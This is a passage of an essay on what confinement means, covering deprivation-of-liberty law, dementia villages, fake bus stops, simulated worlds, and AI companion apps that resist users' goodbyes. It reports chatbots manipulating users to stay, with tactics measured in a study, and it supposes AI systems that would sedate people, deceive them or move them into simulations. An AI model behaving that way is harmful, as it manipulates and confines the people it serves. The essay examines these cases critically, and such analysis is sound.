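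In *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) note that this idea of liberty underpinned the whole judgment, although it appears late in the text. The three barristers had worked on opposing sides of the case.

Berlin made a very similar point in "Two Concepts of Liberty", where he said that mere incapacity to attain a goal is not a lack of political freedom. He borrowed an older writer's example that nobody is unfree because they cannot fly like an eagle. But Berlin did count obstacles that other people create, so an eagle's inability to fly would be more than mere incapacity if someone had clipped its wings.

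Later theorists of negative liberty were more exact. Steiner and Carter ask whether another person's action has made something impossible. Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), distinguishes being unfree from merely not being free. On his account, a patient is free to leave if she is able to, and unfree to leave if she would be able to but for what other people do or are disposed to do. A patient paralysed by a stroke is not free to leave, but nobody has made her unfree.

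They draw this line because they think freedom concerns how people treat one another. The paralysed patient needs treatment or help. A patient someone has paralysed with a drug may need help too, but she also has a complaint against that person, and the obvious remedy is for him to stop.

Eldergill's sentence is correct if "mere" excludes inabilities that other people have caused. His preceding claim, that nobody can restrain a person from doing what they lack the ability to do "at present", is harder to defend. Taken literally, it implies that a jailer cannot restrain a sleeping prisoner. Sales and Simler avoid that result by considering what would happen when the prisoner woke, but they do not discuss someone who has made sure that the prisoner never wakes.

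They say that the state may sometimes have a duty to provide a wheelchair so that a person can leave, and they call this a "wholly different point" from depriving someone of liberty. That is reasonable when the person never had a wheelchair. But a carer who takes away a wheelchair that a woman already uses has stopped her leaving just as surely as if he had locked the door, even though she is now unable to go.

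### A ventilator, a daily sedative and an operation

Suppose Daniel, a patient in a private clinic, catches severe pneumonia, and doctors sedate him for a week so that he can tolerate a ventilator. They would do this for anyone as ill as he is, and they stop as soon as he can breathe on his own. This is not a deprivation of liberty under *Ferreira* and the 2026 ruling. Daniel may still be unfree to leave during that week on Kramer's definition, because other people caused his inability to leave. That would be compatible with the sedation being entirely justified.

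Now suppose that Daniel is well and keeps asking to go home, so the staff give him a sedative every morning to keep him compliant. Each dose would wear off within a day. If the staff stopped giving it, he would wake up and try to leave, and they would prevent him. The 2026 ruling points clearly towards a deprivation of liberty, at least if the state is in some way responsible, and an English court would also call it false imprisonment.

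The draft code for Northern Ireland makes this less certain than it should be. It says that being unable to leave is not always the same as being prevented from leaving, even if the inability is due to "treatment or actions by others". It tells carers to ask whether the person would be allowed to leave if they could. That question makes sense for the code's example, a dying patient on strong painkillers. But Daniel's clinic could leave every door open and promise not to stop him, because the next dose would keep him from reaching one. The code should treat giving him that dose as preventing him from leaving.

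Finally, suppose the staff operate on Daniel and permanently destroy the parts of his brain that he needs to form a wish to leave or to act on one. He lies in bed and responds to nothing. He will never recover, so there is no point in considering what would happen if he did. Sales and Simler write that people so profoundly disabled that they cannot conceive of leaving "are not being deprived of anything". On that wording, the daily sedative deprives Daniel of his liberty, but after the operation he has no liberty left to take. The law would treat what the staff did to him as a terrible injury, but not as a deprivation of liberty.

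This is an inference from the wording, and no judge has said it. Sales and Simler were thinking of illness and disability, not of someone who disables a person on purpose. They call these limitations "innate", which Daniel's are not. Arden excluded conditions that the state had wrongly inflicted, and a judge might extend her reasoning to Daniel. But she was limiting an exception for medical treatment, and a judge who refused the clinic that exception would still have to explain what liberty Daniel has now. Kelly and colleagues point out that nobody can appeal the 2026 ruling to Strasbourg, because it did not decide any individual's rights. So the question will stay open until a real case raises it.

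Steiner, Carter and Kramer would not have this difficulty, because other people made it impossible for Daniel to leave. Their answer would be less comfortable if a milder operation had left him walking and talking but with no interest in going anywhere. They do not measure freedom by what people want, so they would say he was free to leave if he could still walk out, and unfree only if he could no longer form the intention. The 2026 test might handle this case better. Daniel would tell visitors that he liked the clinic, but the judges' remarks about MEG's medication suggest that they would discount contentment that somebody had produced by disabling his judgement.

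It may not matter much that the law of detention does not cover the more destructive operation. Murder also prevents the victim from leaving, and nobody objects when prosecutors charge it as murder rather than false imprisonment. The criminal law punishes serious injury severely, and article 3 of the Convention prohibits inhuman treatment if the state is responsible.

An AI whose only relevant instruction was "do not imprison" would have no such second rule. If it interpreted the instruction by the court's wording, the instruction would forbid it to give people a sedative that wore off overnight but allow it to damage their brains permanently. A designer could prevent this by defining confinement to include any inability to leave that the system caused, compared with what the person could have done if it had not intervened. This definition would cover the daily sedative, the operation, and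 Armstrong's heroin drip in an unlocked room.

The rule would also cover the ventilator, so it would need an exception for medical treatment. Most of the terms could come from *Ferreira*. The system could sedate a patient only as doctors would sedate anyone with the same illness, for no longer than the illness required, and never for a condition the system had caused. It would also have to respect any refusal the patient made while able to decide. A system that wanted people quiet might diagnose illness without good grounds, as some nursing homes seem to have done with schizophrenia, so an independent doctor should confirm the diagnosis and be able to reduce the dose.

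Permanent damage to a person's ability to want or decide things needs a separate, stricter ban. A court can order a clinic to stop sedating Daniel and let him go home, but no order could undo the operation.

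## Dementia villages, false bus stops and simulated worlds

Nobody can yet place a person in a simulated world that they would mistake for the real one. The closest cases are homes for people with dementia. Some build a village around their residents, and others put up a bus stop where no bus comes. Defenders of these practices say both are kinder than a locked ward or a heavy dose of antipsychotics, but both can also keep people from leaving.

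### A village with one entrance

De Hogeweyk, a dementia village in the Dutch town of Weesp, near Amsterdam, has a supermarket, a pub, a theatre and a hairdresser. Costello's *Does this extraordinary Dutch community hold the secret to a good life* reports that 188 people with advanced dementia live there, seven to a house. Staff match housemates by how they used to live, so one household may have potatoes and folk music while another has sushi. Residents stay for about two years on average, and the village expects to look after them until they die.

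The houses form a ring around the streets and gardens. The site measures 130 by 95 metres and has a single central entrance, according to *De Hogeweyk*, a description by DVA, a firm that worked on the design. This is about a two-hundredth of the area Guzzardi had on Asinara. Residents can walk around inside as they like. But under the *Huisregels* (house rules) of Vivium Zorggroep, the foundation that runs the village, they cannot go out alone through the closed doors and receptions unless their care plan allows it. They can leave with relatives or volunteers, according to the *Rapport van het vervolginspectiebezoek aan Stichting Vivium Zorggroep, locatie Hogewey in Weesp* (2020) by the Dutch health inspectorate, Inspectie Gezondheidszorg en Jeugd.

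VGN and ActiZ (2024), two associations of Dutch care providers, note that the law does not define a closed ward. They take it to mean a ward that residents cannot leave at will because they cannot open the door themselves. By that definition, De Hogeweyk is a very large closed ward for anyone whose care plan does not allow them out alone. *Association between freedom of movement and health of nursing home residents* gives an estimate of 50,000 people with dementia in closed units across the Netherlands. De Hogeweyk's residents have more space and more to do than most of these people, but they are hardly freer to go home.

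Most of the villagers would count as confined under Lady Hale's acid test, but judges following the UK's 2026 ruling would probably decide that a contented villager was not confined. The Dutch Care and Coercion Act instead requires staff to justify and review restrictions on the movements of someone who cannot decide for herself, even if she does not object, though her contentment may affect what they decide.

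Outside checks are useful even in a much-admired place. In May 2019 inspectors found that De Hogeweyk wholly or largely failed nine of the ten standards tested. By February 2020 it wholly or largely met eleven of thirteen. The staff had become warmer and knew the residents better, but some residents had listening devices switched on at night that their files did not mention.

### A bus that never comes

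German nursing homes had been putting up false bus stops for more than ten years when Lorey examined the ethics of the practice in *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia* (2019). A stop may have a bench, a shelter, a timetable and a real street sign. When a resident becomes anxious and insists on going home, staff take her to the stop, where she sits down to wait.

When a resident waits at the fake bus stop at a home in Düsseldorf, staff tell her that the bus is coming later and invite her in for coffee. Five minutes later she has forgotten that she wanted to leave, according to the home's director, quoted in SevenPonds' *Facilities create fake bus stops for patients with dementia*. At a home in Stockholm, described in ScandAsia's *Fake bus stop calms Swedish dementia patients*, the manager sits on the bench with residents while they reminisce.

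Lorey argues that people who cannot detect a deception cannot choose to walk away from it, so a false bus stop reduces their autonomy further than dementia already has. A resident who does see through it may be distressed and stop trusting the staff. But care workers report that the stops calm people down, and the alternative may be a sedative. Lorey would allow a false stop as a last resort for the resident's benefit, but not to save staff time. When Lorey wrote, nobody had studied the effects on residents, so the claim that they benefit rested on what staff had noticed.

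Lorey also distinguishes putting up a false stop, which is a deception, from telling a resident that the bus will come in a few minutes, which is a lie. The difference seems slight, since a timetable is meant to make people expect a bus.

If the front door is open, a false bus stop keeps the resident in. If the door is locked, she could not have left anyway, and the stop only keeps her from finding this out. The stop works because she knows there is a world outside and wants to go there. Staff have given her a false belief about how to reach that world, which is misrepresentation in Pettit's sense, but they have not hidden it from her.

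### Real haircuts

Critics say De Hogeweyk deceives its residents on a much larger scale. Adams and Chivers (2021), in *Deception and Design*, compare it to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who does not know that his home town is a television set. They describe a walled community with a plan like a prison's, where nurses dress up as cashiers and the residents know only one world. They also quote a writer who suggests that the village has its own false bus stop, but the evidence for this is weak. The writer says only "perhaps" about the stop's purpose, and other accounts place such stops in other homes.

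Eloy van Hal, a founder, told Costello that the comparison is a journalist's fantasy. The village has a real hairdresser, and the shopkeeper is not an actor. Neighbours come in to eat at the restaurant, and the village hosts a polling station at elections. Van Hal says residents pay for what they buy, but 99% Invisible's *Model Village* reports that no money changes hands at the checkout. Either way, the groceries are real, and somebody cooks them for dinner.

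This is a good answer to the charge of deception but not to the charge of confinement, because prisons have real barbers too. Van Hal seems to accept this. He told Costello that he would make the village more open if he designed it today, since "you cannot lock them in". 99% Invisible reports that new regulations could allow the village to unlock its entrance. The Dutch government told the lower house of parliament in a written answer that homes should weigh the risks for each resident separately. If going out alone would be dangerous for someone, a carer could go with them.

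Adams and Chivers also report the experience of Pieter Sijpkes, whose sister lives in De Hogeweyk. Her daughters told him she was restless there, but that they could now sleep at night because she was safe. This suggests that relatives should not be the only judges of whether a resident is content.

### How the residents fare

The most detailed comparison comes from a similar village in Dax, in south-west France. *Healthcare Utilization Among Older Adults With Dementia in France* (2026) compared its residents with people in ordinary nursing homes during 2021 and 2022. The villagers' hospital stays averaged 10.5 days, against 15.2 for the nursing home residents. Among those who died, 9 per cent of villagers died in hospital, against 31 per cent of nursing home residents. The researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups but warn that some may remain. Any home that prefers to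 care for dying residents in their own beds will also send fewer of them to hospital, whether or not it is designed as a village.

Earlier results from Dax were more striking. In Village Landais Alzheimer's *Very encouraging first lessons*, the lead researcher reports that residents showed no cognitive decline in their first six to twelve months, a period in which people with Alzheimer's disease usually get worse. These were unpublished interim results, and her team was still collecting comparison data from eleven nursing homes.

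van Liempd, Bolt and Luijkx (2025), in *Freedom of movement and health of nursing home residents with dementia*, looked more directly at locked doors. They compared 63 residents of closed homes, who could not leave their unit alone, with 61 residents of semi-open homes, who could use the whole building and its garden but not the street. The two groups did not differ significantly on any measure of health. The study was small and measured everyone only once, and an earlier study that followed residents as they moved from a closed home to a semi-open one found that their quality of life improved. Since both groups lived behind a locked front door, neither result can show what would happen if a home opened it.

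A day centre in north-west England has built a village street with a pub, a post office and a record shop, all filled with objects from the 1920s to the 1980s. The shops are stage sets, but people go home at the end of the day. For *Evaluating the Impact of the UK's First Day Center Dementia Village* (2026), Readman, Collins and colleagues interviewed eleven staff and eleven people with dementia, who mostly liked the village. One care worker said that visitors smile because they think they are somewhere else. The researchers interviewed only people who could consent, so they did not hear from those most likely to believe that the street was real. They call for research on the ethics of increasingly immersive dementia care.

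Good results would be a reason to build more villages, but they could not show that residents are free to leave, since inmates of a well-run prison might also be healthy.

### Nozick's tank

A dementia village can mislead only people whose memory is failing, and anyone who walks far enough will reach its edge. A full simulation could also mislead people with healthy memories, and nobody could reach its edge by walking.

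The best-known thought experiment about such a world is the experience machine, from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most readers would refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. In his view, they also want to do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than one that people have made.

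Nozick used the experience machine to ask what makes a life go well, and it is much less useful for understanding confinement. Its users choose to enter, pick their experiences from a large library, and come out of the tank every two years for a few minutes or hours to pick more. Presumably they could then decide not to go back in. Refusing to plug in does not show that the people inside are prisoners, just as refusing to join a monastery does not show that monks are prisoners.

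In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a version of the experience machine thought experiment that is closer to captivity. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, then asked whether they would want to return to reality. About half wanted to stay in the machine. When he added that in reality they were inmates of a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent wanted to stay. These answers may show only that people prefer a familiar or pleasant life to something worse. The students were also asked to choose, so an operator could not use their answers to justify keeping people in a machine without asking them.

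### Are virtual options real?

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that life in virtual reality can be fully worthwhile. He thinks Nozick's experience machine is a poor model for it, mainly because the machine's users have their experiences programmed in advance. A user in the tank who seems to be choosing a career is following a script she selected earlier. In ordinary virtual reality, users make their choices as they go, usually know they are in a virtual world, and can meet other people.

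Chalmers also argues that virtual objects are real. On his view a virtual tree is a digital object, made of data in a computer. It exists whether or not anyone is thinking about it, and it can affect other things, for instance by blocking a player's path. He concedes that it may not be a genuine tree. But some virtual things, such as a conversation or a game of chess, are as genuine as their physical counterparts.

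If this is right, a choice made in a simulation is a real choice, and a rich simulation could offer more options than the world outside. Someone who cannot walk could climb mountains there, and a person with little money could own a house. An AI that moved everyone into such a world could therefore argue that it had made them freer.

Chalmers's view gives that argument less support than it first seems to, because even if virtual things are real, they may not be what the person inside takes them for. Suppose Ruth is living in a simulation without knowing it and decides to visit her sister. The machine produces a convincing copy of the house and of the sister. Chalmers could say that the house is a real digital object and that Ruth really decided to go. But it is not her sister's house, and the woman who opens the door is not her sister. Ruth has lost the option of seeing her sister, and she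 doesn't know it because the copy is convincing.

### Counting, leaving and knowing

There are at least three ways to test whether a simulation confines someone. An options test counts the things she can do, an exit test checks whether she can leave, and a knowledge test checks whether she knows there is a world outside the simulation.

Suppose Ruth could do 200 different things this week in her home town. A company builds a simulated city that offers 1,000 others. If she can come and go, she has 1,200 options altogether. If the company disables the exit, she has 1,000. (Real options would be much harder to count, but round numbers are enough to show how the tests work.)

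| Situation | Options | Can she leave? | Does she know there is an outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth visits the city for a holiday, with a working exit | 1,200 | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth visits, and the company disables the exit | 1,000 | No | Yes |
| The company connects Ruth while she sleeps. A blue door would end the session, but she takes it for a shop door | 1,200, of which she knows 1,000 | Only by accident | No |
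| Ruth enters freely for ten years, and the company erases her memory of entering | 1,000 | Not for ten years | No |
| Ruth tries out a bare virtual room with 5 things to do and a marked exit | 205 | Yes | Yes |

The options test gives the wrong answer in the second row. With the exit disabled, Ruth has five times as many options as she had at home, so a simple count implies that the company has made her better off. But that count combines two acts: building the city, which gave her 1,000 options, and disabling the exit, which took away 200. She could have had the city without the lock, just as the man in Locke's locked room could have been with the person he wanted to see with the door open. It is better to compare her situation with the same simulation and a working exit, in which case disabling the exit can only reduce what she can do. The test also gives the wrong answer in the last row,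 where the bare room is dull but Ruth can walk out of it.

The knowledge test fails in the second row too. Ruth knows exactly where she is, but this does not help her get out. Knowledge can still be useful to a captive, because someone who knows she is confined can complain or ask for help.

The blue door is a harder case for the exit test, since nobody guards it and nothing would stop Ruth from walking through. Some care homes similarly disguise their exits so that residents with dementia do not recognise them. Under the American *Restatement of Torts*, a way out does not make confinement incomplete unless the captive knows about it. The exit test should likewise count only exits that the person knows how to use.

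Even a clearly marked exit might be false. Many machines in science fiction respond to an attempt to leave by simulating a successful escape. If Ruth pressed the button and woke up in a convincing copy of her bedroom, she could not tell that she was still in the tank. Someone outside would have to watch her get up to confirm that she had really left.

The exit test therefore seems the best of the three, provided that the person knows about the exit and outsiders can check that it works. By this test, most residents of De Hogeweyk are confined, however much the village offers them. Confinement may well be justified for someone who would walk into traffic. For such a resident, an accompanied trip whenever she asked for one would be the closest safe substitute for an exit.

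### Entering freely and then forgetting

In the fourth row of the table, Ruth wanted to spend ten years in the city without the nagging thought that it was a simulation, so she asked the company to remove that thought and to keep her there for the full term. She now has plenty of options but no exit, and she does not know that she consented.

The House of Lords considered agreed confinement in *Herd v Weardale Steel* (1915). A miner went down a pit for a shift due to end at about 4 pm. During the morning he refused to do work he thought unsafe and asked to come up. His employers kept him waiting until about 1.30, although the lift had been free for twenty minutes. He lost his claim for false imprisonment because he had gone down on terms that did not entitle him to the lift until the end of his shift. An operator of simulated worlds might rely on the same argument, at least until the ten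 years were up.

But the miner knew where he was and when he would get out, and he could ask to leave. Nadia could also ask her colleague for her purse back at any time. Ruth gave up that kind of control when she had the memory erased, because without it she cannot ask to leave.

Forgetting would matter little over a short period. If a cinema could make people forget for two hours that they were watching a film, most of the audience would not feel they had been held captive. Forgetting matters more over ten years, because a person's interests may change in ways she did not foresee. Ruth's sister may fall ill, for example, and Ruth would surely want to know. Nozick's two-year breaks offer a reasonable solution. The operator could wake her at fixed intervals with her memory restored, tell her what has happened outside and ask whether she wants to go back in. If she refused, her original agreement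 should not bind her, whatever its terms.

### Serving a sentence in a simulation

Writers on punishment have considered simulations that people would want to escape. In 2013 the philosopher Rebecca Roache discussed how future technology might make sentences more severe, in response to a case in which a couple had starved and beaten a four-year-old boy to death. She explored the idea without recommending it. One possibility was to copy an offender's mind into a computer and run it a million times faster than normal. The copy could then serve a 1,000-year sentence in under nine hours.

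The law of detention would be difficult to apply here. Article 5 covers only confinement for a material time, and judges have always measured that time by the same clock for the prisoner and everyone else. By that clock, the copy's sentence lasts about as long as one night of Jalloh's curfew, even though the copy has lived through ten centuries. If the test is meant to protect people from what confinement does to them, judges should surely use the time the prisoner experiences. They would first have to decide whether a copied mind is a person with any liberty to lose.

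In 2024 the science communicator Hashem Al-Ghaili published a concept for a prison called Cognify, which would implant artificial memories in offenders, including memories of the crime from the victim's perspective, after which they could go home within minutes. No such device exists. If one did, it would hardly confine anyone, but it would permanently alter what offenders believed about their own past, which might be worse than a short prison sentence.

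Existing uses of virtual reality in criminal justice are far milder. In a 2018 experiment in Spain, men convicted of domestic violence wore headsets that put them in the body of a woman while a virtual man shouted at her. Afterwards they were better at recognising fear in women's faces. In California, a charity has brought headsets to people in solitary confinement, who can look around Paris or a Thai market from inside a metal enclosure. The headsets give them some new experiences, and perhaps some options, but they are still imprisoned.

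### A utopia made of polygons

Some people who write about AI safety have considered a simulated world as a way to avoid catastrophe. One obstacle to building a "friendly" AI, meaning one that reliably does what is good for people, is that human values are hard to state in terms of physics. To avoid this problem, a participant in an online discussion suggested that people first design a fairly simple virtual world, built of polygons and textures like a video game, that they would be happy to live in. They would then give a powerful AI the goal of making all conscious experience match life in that world. Ordinary human brains would be connected to the virtual world from outside.

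The proposer admitted that this would waste much of the future's potential, but meant it as a lower bound, an outcome at least better than everyone dying. Another participant doubted that it would be a utopia unless the people inside could become wiser and their conclusions could make a difference. A third suggested an archipelago of virtual worlds with free movement between them. That would give people many more options, but every exit would lead to another part of the simulation.

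The most forceful critic objected that you are powerless if someone controls your reality. The proposer replied that ordinary humans will be powerless, almost by definition, in any world with superhuman intelligences, and that the only alternatives are to stop such systems from being built or to upgrade every human. This may be a fair defence of the plan as better than extinction, but it does not show that the people inside would be free, since the proposer concedes that they would have no power over the system running their world.

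The proposer also wanted to give everyone control buttons, such as one to stop pain, that nobody else could take away. The critic pointed out that people can already escape online harassment by switching off their computers, and that this does not work very well. An off switch helps little if using it means losing everything the person values.

Under this plan, people in the simulated worlds might have nowhere else to go, because the proposer was content for the AI to consume the rest of the universe in pursuit of its goal. The AI could then truthfully say that it was not keeping anyone from the outside world, because it had used that world up. A designer who required every simulated world to have a working exit would also need to require the AI to leave a habitable world outside.

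## Companion apps that resist goodbye: nudging and the freedom to leave

Unlike Ruth, who could not leave her simulated city once the company had disabled the exit, users of AI companion apps know they can leave at any time by closing the app. Hundreds of millions of people use these apps to talk with a chatbot that plays a friend, a romantic partner or a therapist. The makers earn money mostly from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, which gives them a reason to keep people talking. When a user says goodbye, some of the chatbots discourage her from leaving.

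### Two hundred goodbyes for each app

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six widely used apps to find out how often this happens. An AI model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then sending a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times for each app, and two of them judged whether the chatbot's reply to each farewell was emotionally manipulative.

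In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies were manipulative. The figure was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is meant to support mental health, produced no manipulative replies.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, demanded an answer to a question, or hinted at something interesting the user would miss. In about one in eight, the chatbot described holding the user back, for instance by grabbing her arm.

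The study can't show whether the companies wanted these replies. A developer may have written instructions that produce them, or they may be a side effect of training a model to hold people's attention. On some of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a few may be clingy by design. Many real users also leave without saying goodbye. Only 11.5 per cent of about 20,800 recorded conversations on Flourish included a farewell, though people said goodbye more often after long conversations.

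### Eighty-two seconds

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They asked 1,161 American adults to talk with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. A button to end the conversation then appeared, but people could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar farewell and reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The last column of the table shows their ratings.

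| Jessie's reply | Average stay after the goodbye | Further messages sent | Wish to give up the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Jessie needs the user and begs her to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Jessie demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Jessie has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
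| Jessie grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The promise of one more thing worked best, adding 82 seconds. It did no measurable harm to the app's reputation, whereas begging and pretending to use force put people off. A company that wanted to keep its users longer without annoying them would therefore choose that promise.

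People stayed out of curiosity after the hook, and often out of anger after the other replies, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it. One participant, whose arm Jessie had pretended to grab, offered to talk again after eight that evening.

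Nobody would call 82 seconds captivity, especially with an exit button on the screen. If the hook worked equally well every day, it would keep a daily user in the app for about eight extra hours a year, but nobody has measured whether the effect lasts, and users might learn to ignore it. The HBS AI Institute (2026), summarizing the research, reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the app if they notice the manipulative intent.

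### Nudges and how easy they are to resist

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a gentler kind of steering popular with governments in their book *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as a change in how options are presented that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. For example, a cafeteria can nudge customers towards fruit by putting it at eye level, but banning cake would not count as a nudge.

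The meaning of "easy to avoid" is less obvious when the influence works on someone's mind. In 2013, the philosopher Yashar Saghai proposed that an influence is easily resistible if the person can notice the pressure and hold back the impulse it triggers, and if nothing in the situation makes it hard for her to use those abilities. The fruit passes this test because a customer who wants cake can see what the cafeteria has done and reach past the apples.

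Most adults can recognise Jessie's hook as a trick and press the button without much effort, so it probably passes Saghai's test for them, though less clearly than the fruit does. A lonely teenager who has talked to the same character every night for a year may find it much harder, particularly if the character says that she is all it has. How easy a message is to resist therefore depends on the person as well as the message.

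In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung described a more powerful form of steering, which she called the hypernudge. A cafeteria has one layout for everybody, but a digital service can collect data about each user, arrange her choices accordingly, and keep rearranging them in response to what she does. If she learns to ignore one appeal, the service can replace it with another. Such a system might pass Saghai's test on any single day but fail it over a year, because the user would have to keep noticing new forms of pressure while the system learned which ones she missed.

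### How well steering works

Whether a hypernudge could hold anyone depends on how strong it is, and researchers disagree about the strength of even ordinary nudges. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 results from earlier research and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, a little under half of the usual spread in behaviour between people.

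That average is probably too high, because researchers tend to publish experiments that worked and leave the others unpublished. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and the average fell to 0.04. Their analysis of the combined data favoured neither an overall effect nor the absence of one. They found fairly good evidence that information and reminders have no effect on average, but the evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, such as which option applies if a person does nothing. They also accepted that some nudges might work.

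The blog Data Colada objected that any average of such different studies is meaningless. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) develops this point with a new analysis. The corrected average is close to zero partly because the statistical models assume that effects are spread evenly around it, which implies that many nudges backfired and the results went unpublished. Even if this is true, the nudges that worked as intended had an average effect between 0.26 and 0.44.

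For a person's freedom to leave, the variation in nudges' effects matters more than the average effect. A government sending one letter to a million people needs to know what a typical nudge does, but a system designed to keep one person from leaving could try hundreds of nudges on her and keep using whichever worked.

Conversation seems to influence people more than layout does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about political issues. When the researchers told the models to rely on facts and evidence, a conversation of about nine minutes moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up with one model, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

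Some of these results count against Yeung's worry. Giving the models personal information about the people they talked to added less than half a point. In another test, the researchers generated at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This is closer to a hypernudge, and it added 2.3 points for models with openly available weights but well under one point for the leading commercial models. However, these were short political conversations with models from May 2025 or earlier, while a companion app has months to learn what keeps a particular user talking.

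Opinions are also a poor guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models tried to get British adults to sign real petitions. People who had talked to a persuasive model were more likely to sign than people who had discussed something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

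This suggests that an AI could keep someone in place without convincing her that staying is a good idea. It might only have to work on the part of her that already half wants to stay. Similarly, the people who lingered with Jessie stayed longer without enjoying the conversation more. But signing a petition is a small act, and the researchers paid people to take part. Nobody has shown that an AI can talk a person out of leaving a job, a marriage or a building, day after day, when she has good reasons to go.

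### Twenty days or a thousand

Suppose Maya is staying at a guest house run by an AI. The gate is always open, and a real bus stops outside. If she has the same 5 per cent chance of leaving each day, her average stay is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20 days.

To keep her there longer, the AI mentions tomorrow's concert when she looks at the timetable and sounds hurt when she talks about home. Eventually her chance of leaving falls to 0.1 per cent a day, and her average stay rises to 1,000 days. She now has a 69 per cent chance of still being there after a year, whereas under the original odds she had about a one in five chance of still being there after a month.

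No single step has to be large. If each new habit the AI adopted cut Maya's daily chance of leaving by a fifth, and the effects multiplied, 18 habits would be enough. Unlike the villagers, who had no way out once the landowner had closed all ten roads, Maya still has every way out she had on the day she arrived.

It would be wrong to conclude from the figure of 0.1 per cent alone that she can't leave. Many people are less likely than that to move out of their own home on a given day, and nobody thinks they are captives. The chance that she leaves combines two others:

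P(she leaves today) = P(she tries to leave today) × P(she succeeds if she tries)

The same 0.1 per cent can come about in different ways. Maya may try to leave only once in a thousand days and always succeed. Or she may try as often as before, on 5 per cent of days, and the AI may stop her 98 per cent of the time. In the first case, the AI has changed what she wants, which raises the same problem as a captive who has come to love his room. In the second, it is about as reliable as a guard who fails to stop a prisoner one time in fifty.

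The numbers don't settle even the second case. If the AI truthfully tells her that the road is icy and she decides to wait for a thaw, she has changed her mind for a good reason. If it invents the ice, it has deceived her. If she knows the road is clear and still wants to go, but puts her bag down each time because she can't bear the pleading, it becomes plausible to say she is unable to leave.

Philosophers have long argued about cases like this last one. In 1968 Keith Lehrer gave a counterexample to the simple view that a person can do whatever she would succeed in doing if she chose to. He described a man with a pathological horror of red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The man would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so it seems that he can't take one.

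One way to tell Maya's situation from his is to see what happens when her reasons change. Suppose she hears that her father is seriously ill. If her chance of leaving that day jumps to 95 per cent, she could have left all along but preferred to stay. If it remains at 0.1 per cent even though she believes the news, badly wants to see him and knows where the bus stops, something is preventing her. A low chance of leaving is not the same as being unable to leave, but a chance that stays low whatever her reasons is good evidence that she can't leave. The test fails if the AI intercepts the message about her father, which is another reason outsiders should be able to reach her.

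### Is she less free?

A judge would probably not call Maya imprisoned on either path. Common-law imprisonment requires complete restraint, and persuasion has not usually counted. In *Lopez v Winchell's Donut House* (1984), an Illinois court rejected a claim by a shop worker who had stayed in a back room while her employers accused her of keeping money from sales. She said she had felt compelled to stay to protect her reputation, but the court held that such moral pressure was not imprisonment. Maya would have an even weaker case under the European Convention, since nobody has confined her to the guest house. A companion app user can likewise go wherever she likes while the chatbot on her phone pleads with her to keep chatting.

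Defenders of negative liberty mostly agree with the judges, because nobody has put an obstacle between Maya and the bus. Carter could say that she has lost one small combination of options, since she can no longer leave without a scene. But if the pleading has made it impossible for her to form the intention to go, on his view and Steiner's she is unfree to leave. Until she loses that ability, a simple count of options gives the same result on both paths, and may even favour the AI, because the concerts add things to do.

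Sunstein has defended nudges on similar grounds, and Mertens and colleagues likewise describe them as leaving freedom of choice unrestricted. Sunstein also argues that nudging is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put the food in some order. The argument holds for cafeterias, but it does not excuse the companion apps, because nothing forces a chatbot to answer a farewell with guilt. Flourish did not do so in 200 conversations. Sunstein could condemn these replies too, because he and Thaler wanted nudges to make people better off by their own judgement. Thaler has since used the term "sludge" for design that makes it harder for people to do what is good for them.

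Defenders of non-domination worry more about who has the power to steer people. Hamilton gives the example of a man shopping online for an engagement ring, who has to browse privately in case advertisements appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. No advertiser has interfered with him, but he already changes his behaviour because of a power he cannot hold to account. The makers of companion apps have a more intimate power of this kind. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users reacted with something like grief. The company had changed their companion's behaviour without needing their agreement, and it could just as easily have made the companion clingier.

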